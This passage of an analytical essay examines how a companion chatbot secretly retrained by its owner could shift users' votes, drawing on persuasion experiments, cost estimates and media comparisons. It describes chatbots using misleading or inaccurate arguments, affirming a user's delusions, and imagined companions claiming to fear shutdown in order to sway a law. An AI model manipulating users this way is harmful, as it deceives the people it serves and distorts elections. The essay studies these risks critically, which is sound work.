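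The set-up may have exaggerated the rise. Dukić and colleagues configured the companions to be "edgy", loyal and judgement-free. When a chatbot accepted a harmful claim, the analysts could press harder on that point. The study included only three companions, so the difference between them and the assistants could also reflect those particular products.

Slachmuijlder, in *Inside the Chatbot Extremism Loop*, points out that the study evaluated chatbots' replies, not changes in people. In one conversation, the user persuaded the chatbot Nomi, which ended up announcing that it would no longer defend feminism. Real users whose opinions are repeated back to them might well become more convinced, as in the experiments by Rathje and colleagues, but the analysts were playing roles, so the study could not measure a change in their beliefs. Ten prompts also take only minutes, so the results are little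 evidence of how a chatbot affects someone who has treated it as a friend for six months.

### Users who lose touch with reality

The most alarming evidence about long use comes from individual cases. Journalists and researchers use "AI psychosis" to describe people who struggle to tell fiction from reality after long involvement with a chatbot. It is not an established diagnosis, and *An Echo Chamber of One* (2026) examines whether it should become one. Dukić and colleagues describe users who came to believe that a chatbot had access to hidden truths, or who took its replies to confirm conspiracy theories they already suspected. These beliefs often developed gradually from conversations that seemed harmless.

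The man behind the 2021 Windsor attack, who planned to kill Queen Elizabeth II, had a long relationship with an AI "girlfriend" on Replika. He came to see it as an angelic being guiding his destiny. According to Dukić and colleagues, the chatbot kept affirming him as he developed the plan, though it did not explicitly advocate terrorism.

Such cases show that extreme outcomes occur among heavy chatbot users, but not how often, because nobody has counted the similar users who came to no harm. They also can't show what the chatbot contributed, because someone who is becoming delusional may sleep less, withdraw from friends and talk to a chatbot all night. The heavy use could be a symptom, a cause or both. Coincidence alone would produce many cases. If one person in 10,000 had a first psychotic episode each year, 10,000 of an app's 100 million users would have one even if the app had no effect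 on anyone.

Companies' chat logs could reveal how these conversations develop. *Long-term Measurements* (2026) notes that logs of ordinary use are much more realistic than laboratory studies, but that they aren't designed to show cause and effect. The users in these cases also supplied the belief themselves, whereas in the companion-app story the app's owner chooses it.

### What nobody has measured

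No published experiment has taken people already attached to a companion chatbot, secretly given some of them a politically slanted version, and measured their opinions months later. Nobody has compared the effect of hearing a chatbot's argument once with the effect of hearing it every week for six months. We would need that comparison to estimate the ceiling in the formula above.

It is also unclear whether trust carries over between subjects. A woman may rely on a companion chatbot's advice about her sister but ignore its opinion of a tax bill, as she might with a friend whose political views she doesn't take seriously.

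## How many people could such a chatbot move?

Popular chatbots have millions of users, so a companion chatbot could change many votes even if most users ignored its political opinions. An estimate depends on how much a political conversation with the chatbot affects a person's vote and how many people would have such a conversation. Researchers know much more about the effect of these conversations than about how many people would have them.

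### Chatbots that argue for a candidate

*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments run before the 2024 American presidential election and the 2025 Canadian and Polish elections. In the United States, 2,306 people exchanged three rounds of messages with an AI model instructed to support either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Before and after the conversation, which took about eight minutes, they rated their preference from 0 (Harris) to 100 (Trump) and said how they would vote if the election were that day. The Canadian and Polish experiments had much the same design.

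The table compares people randomly assigned to opposing chatbots. The Canadian and Polish figures are for chatbots with the standard instructions.

| Election | Gap in candidate preference, in points | Gap in votes for the first candidate, in percentage points | Gap in votes for the second candidate, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States (Harris, Trump) | 2.9 | 3.1 | 2.2 |
| Canada (Carney, Poilievre) | 10.0 | 8.4 | 9.8 |
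| Poland, first round (Trzaskowski, Nawrocki) | 9.9 | 9.5 | 6.3 |

A single slanted chatbot would probably shift voters less than this, because each gap combines the effects of two chatbots pushing in opposite directions. The pro-Harris chatbot raised Harris's share of the vote by 2.1 percentage points between the start and end of the conversation, and the pro-Trump chatbot raised Trump's by 1.4. In Canada, the equivalent gains were 5.0 points for Mark Carney and 7.2 for Pierre Poilievre.

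The chatbots won votes by changing people's preferences and by making some supporters more likely to vote. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* reports that in all three countries the chatbots moved people towards the candidate those people had liked less. Americans who already supported the chatbot's candidate but weren't certain to vote rated their likelihood of voting 4 to 5 points higher than similar people who had talked to the opposing chatbot. In Poland, the chatbots made supporters of Rafał Trzaskowski more likely to vote but not those of Karol Nawrocki, and in Canada they had no clear overall effect on supporters' likelihood of voting.

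Facts mattered here, as in the British experiments. When Lin and colleagues told the chatbots to avoid facts and evidence, the gap in candidate preference fell from 10.0 points to 4.2 in Canada and from 9.9 to 2.2 in Poland. Chatbots supporting right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims in all three countries. But David Rand, one of the senior researchers, pointed out in AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026) that "even arguments built on accurate claims can still mislead by omission". This is the paltering described earlier.

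More than a month later, the researchers questioned the American participants again, and 84% replied. People whose preference had moved during the conversation still showed about a third of that movement. But this figure tracks individuals, some of whom may have moved for reasons unrelated to the chatbot. Between the two randomly assigned groups, the gap in candidate preference was 26% of its original size, too small to distinguish from zero. The group that had talked to the pro-Harris chatbot was still 3.0 percentage points more likely to vote for Harris, but the groups were equally likely to vote for Trump. Because these results are uneven, "about a third" is a rough guess at how much of the effect lasted.

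The chatbots had much larger effects on a less familiar question. Lin and colleagues also asked people in Massachusetts about a ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs. Among 193 people without a strong opinion, those who talked to a chatbot arguing for the measure ended up 22.7 points more favourable than those who talked to one arguing against it. Most Americans had known about Trump for years, but few had probably thought much about the regulation of psychedelics. A chatbot's owner might therefore shift opinion more in a local race or an obscure referendum than in a presidential election.

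Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) notes that participants also knew the AI would try to persuade them. Users of the retrained companion would have no such warning, which might make them less resistant. But unlike the participants, they wouldn't have agreed to talk about an election for eight minutes.

### Chatbots that lean without instructions

A chatbot can also influence votes when nobody has told it to. In *Hidden Persuaders*, Potter, Lai and colleagues (2024) first asked 18 language models, 100 times each, to choose between Joe Biden and Donald Trump, then the expected candidates. Sixteen models chose Biden every time. The slant was generally weaker before post-training. Mixtral, for example, chose Trump 53 times out of 100 before it and never afterwards. The researchers couldn't tell which part of post-training was responsible.

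They then recruited 935 registered voters. Of these, 695 had five exchanges about the candidates' policies with Claude 3 Opus, Llama 3 or GPT-4 Turbo, and the other 240 wrote their own thoughts on political topics. The researchers didn't instruct the models to persuade anyone, but all three gave answers that favoured Biden, even when talking to Trump supporters. Among the people who talked to a model, Biden's lead grew from 0.7 to 4.6 percentage points.

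That widely quoted result compares people's answers before and after the conversation. People who talked to a model leaned 1.5 to 2.3 points further towards Biden on a 100-point scale, depending on the model, than people who only wrote down their thoughts. Undecided people moved most, and 24% of them shifted to Biden. Biden's existing supporters didn't move on average, mainly because many had started at the top of the scale.

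The effect of a model's lean seemed to depend on the voter. Llama 3, the most pro-Biden of the three, had the largest effect on undecided voters, raising their average lean towards Biden from 50% to 57%. GPT-4 Turbo leaned least and had no clear effect on them. Trump supporters moved by 3.3 points with GPT-4 Turbo but only 0.8 with Llama 3, and some complained of bias and became more committed to Trump. The link between a subtler lean and a larger effect on Trump supporters was weak enough to be due to chance, but if it is real, it would suit an owner who prefers Kokotajlo's "very slight tilt".

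Potter and colleagues didn't question people again, so nobody knows how long the changes lasted. Aldahoul and Ibrahim (2025) found a similar immediate effect in a separate experiment, reported in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*. Voters who discussed a policy issue with a model moved 3.5 percentage points towards the model's position. People who followed the news or were used to language models were no harder to move.

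More recent evidence about ChatGPT shows a much weaker slant, and one that varies with the user. For *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), the Algorithms+Elections Project, a research group at Princeton, had 160 Americans put political questions to their own ChatGPT accounts in the last days before the midterm elections. Two other AI models judged the answers and found an outright recommendation of a candidate in only 2 of 576 answers to people who asked for voting advice. When ChatGPT could draw on its memory of the user, its answers shifted towards the user's own party by about a tenth of a point on a seven-point scale. Earlier experiments would lead us to expect this mirroring, which gives neither party an overall advantage unless one party's supporters use ChatGPT more.

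### Why points are not votes

In the experiment by Potter and colleagues, people's average lean towards Biden rose by 1.6 points, from 50.8% to 52.4%, while Biden's lead over Trump rose by 3.9 percentage points. These figures from the same conversations differ because the average lean reflects how strongly people prefer a candidate, while the lead depends only on which candidate each person would vote for.

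The average change in support for a candidate doesn't show how many votes a chatbot would change, because that depends on how many people are close to the middle. Suppose 100 people rate their support for a candidate at 20 out of 100. If a chatbot moves all of them to 30, average support rises by 10 points, but all 100 still vote for the opponent. Now suppose four of the 100 start at 45 instead, and the chatbot moves only those four, to 55. Average support rises by only 0.4 points, but four people change their vote.

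A 3.9-point rise in Biden's lead could mean that about 2% of people switched from Trump to Biden, that about 4% were undecided and chose Biden, or some mixture. Each person who switches adds two votes to the lead, because Trump loses one and Biden gains one, while each undecided person who chooses Biden adds one.

### Getting people to listen

In the voting experiments, the researchers paid people to talk to the chatbot. A campaign has to find its own audience, and Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) argue in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* that reaching people matters as much as how persuasive the chatbot is. They first compared chatbots with ordinary campaigning. In one experiment, 5,198 people either talked with Claude 3.5 Sonnet about lower college fees for undocumented immigrants, watched a three-minute video of a teacher making the case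 for them, or watched an unrelated video. The chatbot and the teacher's video each raised support by about 13 percentage points, and about 5 points of the increase remained after five weeks.

Another experiment, with 5,267 people, compared the chatbot with 30- to 60-second campaign advertisements on three issues, including one where it argued the conservative side. The newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet was no more persuasive than the advertisements. On one measure the advertisements did slightly better, although they took much less of the viewer's time.

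Chen and colleagues then estimated what a campaign would have to pay for each person it persuaded:

cost per persuaded person = cost of reaching one person / share of those people persuaded

The researchers bought ads on Meta's platforms inviting people to talk to a chatbot, both with and without a $1 reward. They also worked out the cost of conversations with members of Prolific, a panel of people paid to take part in research.

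| Method | Cost of reaching one person | Share assumed to be persuaded | Cost per persuaded voter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video advertisement | $0.05 | 0.05% | $100 |
| Chatbot, invitation by advertisement | $3.68 | 5% | $74 |
| Chatbot, invitation and $1 reward | $2.64 | 5% | $53 |
| Chatbot, paid research panel | $2.39 | 5% | $48 |

The chatbot looks cheaper than advertising because Chen and colleagues assume that an advertisement keeps only 1% of its experimental effect in real life, since people don't watch closely, while a chatbot keeps all of its effect. The 1% was the lowest answer from the 12 experts they consulted. With the median answer of 14%, an advertisement would persuade someone for about $7, far less than any of the chatbot methods. The estimate also counts changes of mind about a policy as "votes", and these are probably easier to obtain than changes of vote.

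Reach would limit such a campaign more than cost. The advertisement with the $1 reward reached 8,253 people, but only 73 (fewer than 1%) said at least two things to the chatbot. Chen and colleagues calculated that showing it to 130 million American adults, about half of the total, would win 57,000 votes. They concluded that chatbots did not currently pose a substantially greater threat of mass persuasion than existing methods, though this could change as more people used them.

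The owner in the companion-app story wouldn't have to pay for attention, because users already open the app every day. Attention made up nearly all of the chatbot's cost in Chen and colleagues' estimate. Generating a conversation cost them about five cents, so if 5% of users were persuaded, as the researchers assume, the owner would pay about $1 per person persuaded. That leaves out the price of the company and any income lost when annoyed users leave, and users would still have to have a political conversation with the chatbot.

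### How large is the audience?

Companies usually publish weekly or monthly user numbers, so daily figures are hard to find. Chen and colleagues cite an estimate of 121 million daily users in March 2025 for six assistants combined, including ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok. The audience is certainly larger now. According to The News in Data's *ChatGPT reached a billion weekly users in under four years*, OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users by late September 2026. Google claimed 900 million monthly users for Gemini in May, although the research firm Sensor Tower put the number at 662 million. Sensor Tower also estimated 245 million for Claude. Meta last gave a figure for Meta AI in May 2025, when it claimed a billion monthly users. Grok had 117 million in March 2026.

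These totals may count some people more than once. Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users* notes that OpenAI has acknowledged in its own research that people with several accounts or devices create duplicates.

Companion apps have far fewer users than the assistants. Talkie, one of the most popular, had more than 30 million monthly users in July, according to a Chinese market report, 中华网's *7月海外AI应用市场分析* (2026). Like the figures for the assistants, this covers many countries, so far fewer of those users could vote in any one election.

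Only some users ask about politics, and estimates of how many vary widely. The Algorithms+Elections Project cites two figures for the share of American adults who have used AI for election information: 8% from the Pew Research Center and 40% from a survey by the civic organisation NCoC and the Carter Center. It says the answer depends on how you ask. Someone who looked up the opening hours of a polling station with ChatGPT might say yes to a question about "election-related information" and no to one about "deciding how to vote". Timing also matters, because Pew published its figure in June and so can't have counted anyone who first asked in the autumn.

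The AI summaries that now appear above many search results are another source of confusion. In a Pew survey, 65% of Americans said they came across these summaries at least sometimes. Some people who search for a candidate's name will count reading the summary as using AI, and others won't. Pew's data on chatbots suggest that the 40% figure includes more than chatbot conversations. McQue (2026) reports in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* that about half of American adults use chatbots. If everyone in the 40% had asked a chatbot, they would make up about four-fifths of all chatbot users, yet only 42% of users told Pew that they use chatbots to search for information. The 8% figure would be about 16% of chatbot users, which is easier to believe.

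A chatbot's owner can control what the chatbot says but not what a search engine displays above its results. The relevant share for the retrained chatbot is therefore probably closer to the lower figure, unless the chatbot brings up politics unprompted.

### A rough calculation

These pieces can be combined in one formula:

net votes moved = users × share exposed × share who keep using it × net share changing their vote × share of that change lasting to election day

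Suppose a chatbot has 20 million users in one country, all of them voters. In the United States, that would be about 8% of adults. The table gives a cautious case and a severe one, as illustrations rather than forecasts. "Exposed" means the user has at least one conversation in which the chatbot makes its political case. "Net" means the people the chatbot wins over minus those who react against it and move the other way.

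| Input | Cautious | Severe | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share exposed | 15% | 50% | About 16% of chatbot users, if Pew's 8% is right; the severe case needs the chatbot to raise politics itself |
| Share who keep using it | 50% | 90% | No direct measurement |
| Net share changing their vote | 2% | 4% | Gains of 1.4 to 2.1 percentage points in the United States and 5.0 to 7.2 in Canada |
| Share of the change that lasts | one third | one half | About a third of the change in preference a month later, and somewhat more of the change in votes |
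| Net votes moved | 10,000 | 180,000 | |

In the cautious case, 3 million people are exposed, 1.5 million of them keep using the chatbot, 30,000 change their vote and 10,000 of those changes last until election day. In the severe case, 10 million are exposed, 9 million keep using it, 360,000 change their vote and 180,000 of those changes last. For a companion app with three million users, all in one country, the same percentages would change 1,500 votes in the cautious case and 27,000 in the severe case.

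The severe result is 18 times the cautious one. The largest part of the difference, a factor of 3.3, comes from the share of people exposed, which depends heavily on what the owner does. The share who keep using the chatbot has a narrower range in the table, but that range is a guess, because nobody has observed how unpaid users react to a chatbot that becomes partisan.

The share of users who change their vote is the input most likely to be badly wrong. Estimates of it come from people who had a full conversation about an election. Velez and colleagues tested hidden persuasion that reached 60% of users, more than even the severe case assumes, but its brief remarks had no clear effect on a simulated vote. The severe case combines the wide reach of brief remarks with the persuasive effect of a full argument, and a chatbot's owner may not be able to get both.

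That experiment doesn't rule out a large effect either. Its estimated shift of 1 percentage point would amount to 200,000 votes across 20 million users, slightly more than in the severe case. An experiment with about 3,000 participants is too small to distinguish that shift from no effect. Researchers would need a far larger one to rule out changes that could decide an election.

The formula also doesn't account for the many users who are too young to vote, live abroad or stay at home on election day, which would lower the estimate. Repeated conversations could replace some of the persuasion that fades, so the share that lasts might matter less than it seems. An owner could also limit fading by waiting until shortly before the vote, though Potter and colleagues note that campaigns tend to persuade fewer people as election day approaches.

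### The sceptics' case

Some researchers doubt that chatbots will change elections. Ben Tappin, who helped run the British experiments, calls the widespread concern about mass persuasion "rather overblown". In *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?*, he argues that the main obstacle is getting people's attention, because people are busy and most aren't very interested in politics. Far fewer would spend five or ten minutes discussing it with a chatbot than would watch a 30-second advertisement, so the chatbot could be more persuasive and still have a smaller total effect. Chen and colleagues' advertisement supports this, since it offered people a dollar and fewer than one in a hundred had a conversation.

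The operator of a popular chatbot can get around part of the problem by bringing up politics unasked. Someone who would never click on an invitation to discuss immigration may still read a sentence about it in a reply about looking for work. This gives the operator many more chances to say something political, but little time to argue. Tappin's objection therefore still applies to the long, fact-filled conversations that have the largest effects. It is weakest for users who ask the chatbot about an election themselves, and there could be millions of them even if Pew's lower figure is right.

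Sceptics can also point to the small effect of political advertising. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025), a commentary published alongside the study by Lin and colleagues, estimates that such advertising shifts vote choices by less than one percentage point. It adds that people outside an experiment can ignore a chatbot, and that they hear competing messages from other sources. If the chatbot changed the votes of only 0.5% of the people it reached, the number of changed votes in the cautious case would fall from 10,000 to 2,500.

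A small effect can still matter in a close contest. In 2000, George W. Bush won Florida, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes. But targeting one contest shrinks the audience. If 3% of the chatbot's 20 million users lived in the deciding state, the cautious case would move 300 votes there and the severe case 5,400. Either could have changed the result in Florida, but few statewide elections are that close, and the owner would have to guess in advance which ones would be. The main advantage of targeting one contest is that users elsewhere never see the slant, so fewer of them leave or complain. In a small contest with unfamiliar candidates, the chatbot might also change a larger share of votes, as happened with opinions on psychedelic drugs.

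Tappin's main argument is that a chatbot's effect depends on what it is compared with. A persuasive chatbot has a large effect compared with no message, a smaller one compared with a written message, and possibly none compared with a good video. If a campaign would otherwise have reached the same voters with an advertisement, the chatbot's effect is only the difference between the two. He also argues that replacing political advertisements with persuasion chatbots may not leave voters worse informed, because although the chatbots are often inaccurate, the advertisements are full of spin and selective facts too.

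This is a good reason not to treat the 12-point effects of open persuasion as the damage a chatbot would do to democracy. In the companion-app story, however, the effect of the retraining is the difference between the companion after the sale and the companion as it would have been without the sale. The same users would have talked to it about the same things, but it would have had no new political aim. If the old version already leaned the other way, as the models tested by Potter and colleagues leaned towards Biden, that difference could be larger than the effect of the new slant alone. The advertisements would mostly reach users in either case, and the owner's message would be added to them.

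These estimates are all averages, but an owner could do harm without moving the average user. Suppose a chatbot convinced one user in a thousand of a conspiracy theory, raising their belief by 50 points on a 100-point scale, and changed nobody else's. Among 20 million users, that would be 20,000 people, enough to overwhelm an election office with threats or hold a large protest. Average belief would rise by only 0.05 points. If answers varied as much as they did in the British experiments, researchers would need about 1.4 million people in each group to detect that rise. There is no evidence that a chatbot could convince people at that rate, but experiments with a few thousand participants couldn't have detected such an effect.

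## Who would want to do this, and what would hold them back?

Some of the people who might control a chatbot would gain a great deal from a few thousand extra votes or a crowd of committed believers. The table lists six kinds of controller, with what each could gain, the access each would need and the likely cost.

| Controller | Gain | Access needed | Likely cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| An owner with political aims | Votes, or favours from politicians | Authority over the engineers | Lost users, income and staff |
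| A company facing a law it dislikes | A weaker law, or none | Authority over the engineers | Exposure, which could lead to a stricter law |
| A government pressing a domestic company | Less criticism and more support | Power over the company's licences, contracts or executives | Little for the government, but lost foreign users for the company |
| The buyer of a failing app | An audience that already trusts the product | Money to buy the app and engineers to retrain it | The purchase price and lost users |
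| An employee or intruder | Publicity for a cause, money or revenge | Permission, or a stolen password, to change the system prompt | Dismissal or prosecution |
| A movement building its own chatbot | More committed members and donations | An open-weight model and some technical skill | Years spent attracting users |

In *The Persuasion Machine* (2026), an episode of the Scaling Laws podcast, David Rand, one of the researchers behind the voting experiments, said it would be trivial for OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to tilt ChatGPT on a chosen issue. Changing the chatbot's answers would be easy, but changing its users' opinions would be much harder.

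A company could do this to fight a law, even if it had no ideology, and its staff may share its motive because their jobs depend on the outcome. Barnes imagined AI companions telling users that they were afraid of being modified or shut down under a new regulation. Earlier experiments suggest that such an appeal might work. People who spent a month with friendly chatbots became more inclined to believe that AI is conscious. The effects in the voting experiments were largest on an unfamiliar ballot measure, and few voters will know much about a bill on AI licensing. But if a journalist exposed the campaign, the bill's supporters would have a strong new argument for it.

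A government can block foreign rivals, leaving unhappy users with fewer alternatives. However, a company under pressure may do as little as it can get away with. The Chinese developer who told Collier that the party line is a crude outer layer was describing obedience, not a serious attempt to persuade.

An employee or intruder would probably have only hours or days before someone reversed the change. They could still choose when to make it, such as the morning after a shooting or the last weekend before an election. The buyer of a failing app has more time but a shrinking audience, because apps usually fail when people leave or won't pay.

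A movement can't safely rent its model from a large developer. OpenAI's *Political Campaigning Restrictions* bans using its products for campaigning, lobbying or election interference. An open-weight model avoids this problem but comes without users.

### How the chatbot makes money

How much money a company loses when a user leaves depends on how its chatbot makes money. Most users pay nothing. According to *ChatGPT Shows Ads*, 35 million of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users, about 4%, had Plus or Pro subscriptions in October 2025.

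ChatGPT has carried advertisements since February 2026. Altman had once called the idea dystopian (The Decoder's *OpenAI will soon test ads in ChatGPT*), but OpenAI had enormous computing bills to pay. The ads appear below answers on the free plan and on Go, the cheapest paid plan. By the end of August they were bringing in money at a rate of $1 billion a year, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). More than 100,000 advertisers now use the system, which covers 83 countries (The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries*).

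Google is moving the same way. It already runs ads in its AI search summaries and in AI Mode, its conversational search (Southern, 2026, *Ads In Google AI Answers Concentrate In Apparel & Electronics*). Its main chatbot, Gemini, may be next. *Google planea anuncios en Gemini con datos de chats* (Dergarabedian, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, advertised for an engineering director to build advertising into the Gemini app. When the Bureau of Investigative Journalism asked about the job, Google changed the title but kept the duties.

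Both companies want software that can infer from several turns of conversation what someone might buy. At OpenAI, a specialised language model does this before an auction decides which ad to show, as Osmundson (2026) explains in *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads*. Such software would also be useful for political persuasion. In the eight-week experiment by Velez and colleagues, the assistant seldom found a chance to mention basic income. Similar software could be trained to detect such chances, for example when someone is angry about the rent.

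For now, a party can't pay to promote its views in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Ad policies* (2026), updated on 20 November, bar advertisements about candidates, elections, public policy and contested social issues, and all advertisements from governments. OpenAI also promises in *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) that ads don't change the chatbot's answers. But OpenAI wrote these rules and can change them, as it changed its view of advertising. The rules also don't stop an owner from changing the answers directly, because that involves no advertisement.

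Advertising gives a chatbot company a reason to prolong conversations, since longer ones have room for more ads. PPC Land's *ChatGPT opens ads to 700M users* quotes OpenAI's principle that it "does not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT". That principle still allows OpenAI to optimise for habit. It is compatible with the company's push in late 2025 for more daily users, because people can visit every day and stay briefly. Selling placement inside the answers would go further, because a company would have to train its chatbot to favour a customer's product without annoying users. An owner with political aims would need much the same skill.

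How much an owner would lose by giving a chatbot a political slant depends on how the chatbot makes money. OpenAI's $1 billion a year from advertising is less than $1 for each of its more than one billion weekly users, although the figure must be higher where ads run. An American on the Go plan pays $8 a month, or $96 a year. Suppose a political slant drives away 2.5% of a hypothetical companion app's three million users, or 75,000 people. The owner would lose $75,000 a year if each user was worth $1 a year in advertising, and $7.2 million if each paid $96. A billionaire, party or state that subsidises the app can ignore either loss.

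### What happened when Sinclair bought television stations

The 2.5% figure comes from research on how a new owner affects a television station's established audience. Sinclair Broadcast Group, a large, right-leaning American company, requires its local stations to air centrally produced political segments. In 2017, a former official in Donald Trump's White House presented some of them. That September, Sinclair bought stations from a smaller company, Bonten Media Group, including ten that produced their own news.

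Two political scientists analysed transcripts from 743 stations across the country. They compared changes in the news at stations Sinclair had just bought with changes at other stations in the same local markets. A big national story would affect both groups, so any difference in how they changed probably came from the new owner.

The newly bought stations increased the share of their news devoted to national politics by about three percentage points, a rise of a quarter over the usual level, and cut the share for local politics by about 1.5 points. Their language also moved to the right, measured by how often they used phrases typical of Republicans or Democrats in Congress. The shift was small compared with the differences between members of Congress, but it was enough to move a station from the middle of local stations to the right of roughly five in six others.

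Viewers hardly reacted in the first three months of Sinclair's ownership. Each programme lost about 600 households on average, or 2.5% of a typical audience, which was too few to distinguish from no loss. Stations that Sinclair had owned for longer drew about 7,000 fewer households than their local competitors, nearly 30% of a typical audience. Viewers may drift away over years, or Sinclair may tend to buy weak stations.

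Sinclair may have made the changes more to save money than for political reasons. A national segment costs little to show on another hundred stations, whereas local reporting costs money in every town. Coverage of scandals involving Trump also increased, which a purely partisan owner would have avoided. Retraining a chatbot, by contrast, adds an expense, so an owner who does it for political reasons has to want the result enough to pay for it.

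The audience figures are probably the most useful part of the comparison. People watch local news for the weather, sport and crime as well as politics, so a change in the politics alone may not make them switch channel. Chatbots have even more uses. Someone who relies on a companion chatbot for company, recipes and help with a difficult boss has many reasons to put up with an odd remark about the government. The cautious calculation for a chatbot with 20 million users assumed that half of the people exposed to its politics would stop using it. If only 2.5% did, the chatbot would shift nearly 20,000 votes instead of 10,000.

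The comparison with Sinclair could also be misleading. Sinclair's slant was mild, and its presenters were talking to a whole city. A user who has confided in a companion chatbot for two years may take a political pitch more personally than a Sinclair viewer would, and stop using the chatbot sooner.

### Fox News and the vote

The Sinclair research measured only coverage and audiences, while *The Fox News Effect* (2007), by Stefano DellaVigna and Ethan Kaplan, measured votes. Fox News, a conservative channel, started in October 1996. Cable companies added it at different times, so by the 2000 presidential election only about a fifth of American towns could watch it on cable. The study compared 9,256 towns with and without the channel and found that the Republican share of the presidential vote rose by 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points more in towns that had it.

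"The Fox News Effect: Media Bias and Voting" estimated that Fox News had convinced between 3% and 28% of its viewers to vote Republican. The range is wide because nobody knew exactly how many people watched. If few did, a larger share of them must have been persuaded to produce the same change in a town's vote.

Unlike the chatbot experiments, the Fox News study looked at people in ordinary life. Nobody paid them to watch, and they regularly heard other views, yet the effect still showed up in election results. That makes it harder to argue that slanted media never change votes outside a laboratory. But Fox News offered hours of political programming to people who had tuned in for it, while the retrained companion could say much less about politics because people would be using it for something else.

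### Seven weeks on X's feed

Social media is more similar to chatbots, because software chooses what each person sees. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment with 4,965 American users of Elon Musk's social network in the summer of 2023. The researchers paid them to spend about seven weeks on one of two feeds. One showed posts from the accounts they followed, newest first. The other was X's algorithmic feed, which reorders posts and adds some from other accounts.

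The table shows the difference, in percentage points, between people who switched feeds and similar people who stayed where they were.

| Outcome | Switched algorithm on | Switched algorithm off |
|---|---|---|
| Used X at least as much as before | +5.2 | −1.6 |
| Gave priority to issues Republicans stress | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Called the investigations into Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Lacked a positive view of Ukraine's President Zelensky | +7.4 | −0.8 |
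| Followed conservative accounts | +3.7 | +0.2 |

All the changes after switching the algorithm on were large enough to distinguish from chance, but none of those after switching it off were. Across all the political questions combined, switching it on moved people 0.12 standard deviations to the right, enough to take someone from the middle of the sample past about 5% of the others. Party loyalty and hostility to the other party did not change.

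The algorithm made conservative posts about 20% more likely to appear and posts from news organisations 58% less likely. People who used the algorithmic feed began to follow conservative activists, whose posts would have continued to reach them on the chronological feed. Gauthier and colleagues think this explains why switching the algorithm off had no effect, and why an earlier experiment that switched it off on Facebook and Instagram also found no effect.

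None of this shows that Musk ordered the slant. The experiment took place about a year before he endorsed Trump, and other researchers had found that Twitter's algorithm favoured right-wing posts in 2016, long before he bought the company. The feed also strongly favoured posts with many likes and comments, so it might have leaned right simply because right-wing posts drew more of them.

The experiment on X's feed suggests that a few weeks of slightly slanted material, mixed in with other posts, can shift opinions about current events. That result is more encouraging for a chatbot's owner who wants to sway users than the result of the eight-week experiment with the assistant. The difference may be because about half of the posts in X's feed were political. But the effect may have lasted only because people had followed new accounts. A chatbot has no list of followed accounts, so its slanted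 messages would stop as soon as someone restored the old version, unless it had already sent users to a partisan website or group.

### People choose sources they already agree with

Some researchers doubt that owners matter much, because audiences pick outlets that suit their views. Studies of newspapers tend to find that slant follows readers' tastes more than owners' wishes. If chatbot users behave like newspaper readers, a slanted chatbot will lose users who disagree with it, keep those who agree and change few minds.

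This is a serious objection to a movement's own chatbot, because most of the people who install it will already agree with it. It is a weaker objection to the retrained companion, because its users chose it before it became political. The viewers of Sinclair's new stations were in a similar position, and most of them apparently kept watching for at least three months. An owner might therefore have some time to persuade people before they sort themselves by party, and an owner who retrains the chatbot shortly before an election may not need longer.

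A slanted chatbot could still influence people even if all its users already sympathized with its views. Such people can become more certain, give money or turn out to vote, and they supplied most of the extra signatures in the British petition experiments. In the X experiment, attitudes changed among Republicans and independents but barely among Democrats, although the sample was too small to be sure of the difference.

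### Which restraints would hold?

Users can switch to a rival, which may be free. But most of Sinclair's viewers stayed, even though changing channel is easier than changing chatbot. Switching should be easiest for people who use a chatbot for work, since another will write the same email, and harder for people who use one as a companion, since they would be giving up a relationship. Users who haven't noticed the slant won't leave because of it.

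Some experienced presenters at Sinclair resigned in protest and others complained publicly. The company replaced managers, changed employment contracts to make leaving harder and more expensive, and went ahead with its new coverage. AI engineers may have more power than newsreaders because fewer people can do their jobs, and a training run leaves data and test results that colleagues can see.

Recent disputes at Google show that such staff have some power, but that it is limited. According to *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (Wilkins, 2026), employees of Google DeepMind in London are frustrated by legally binding rules on what they can tell the public. In *‘Nice face of the devil’*, Breese (2026) interviews Sofia Liguori, whose resignation led Google to back down over silencing former staff. One determined person can therefore win a concession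 from a very large company, but someone has to know what is happening first, and a change to a system prompt may involve only two or three people. When a small company builds its app on another developer's model, the developer's staff may never see what the app does. A new owner can also hire engineers who share the cause.

Advertisers discourage open campaigning more than slight bias. OpenAI's rules keep ads away from political persuasion and from conspiracy theories presented as fact, partly because advertisers don't want to appear beside them. Under such rules, a conversation in which the chatbot campaigns openly earns no advertising income, but a single slanted sentence in a chat about flats to rent probably wouldn't stop the ads. The rules also exclude conversations that show unhealthy emotional dependence, so a companion app that relies on such attachment may have few advertisers to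 lose.

Apple and Google could remove the chatbot's app from their stores. In January 2021 they removed Parler, a social network popular with the American right, over violent posts around the attack on the US Capitol. Those posts were public and easy to quote. Apple and Google would find it much harder to name a rule that a mild political slant breaks, and Google would invite suspicion by removing a competitor to its own chatbot, Gemini. People could also still use the chatbot through a web browser.

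OpenAI may have withdrawn its sycophantic update so quickly partly because it feared for its reputation. But when journalists asked about Google's job advertisement, only the title changed. A large company can expect outsiders to keep asking questions, while a failing companion app may have no reputation to protect and no journalists interested in it.

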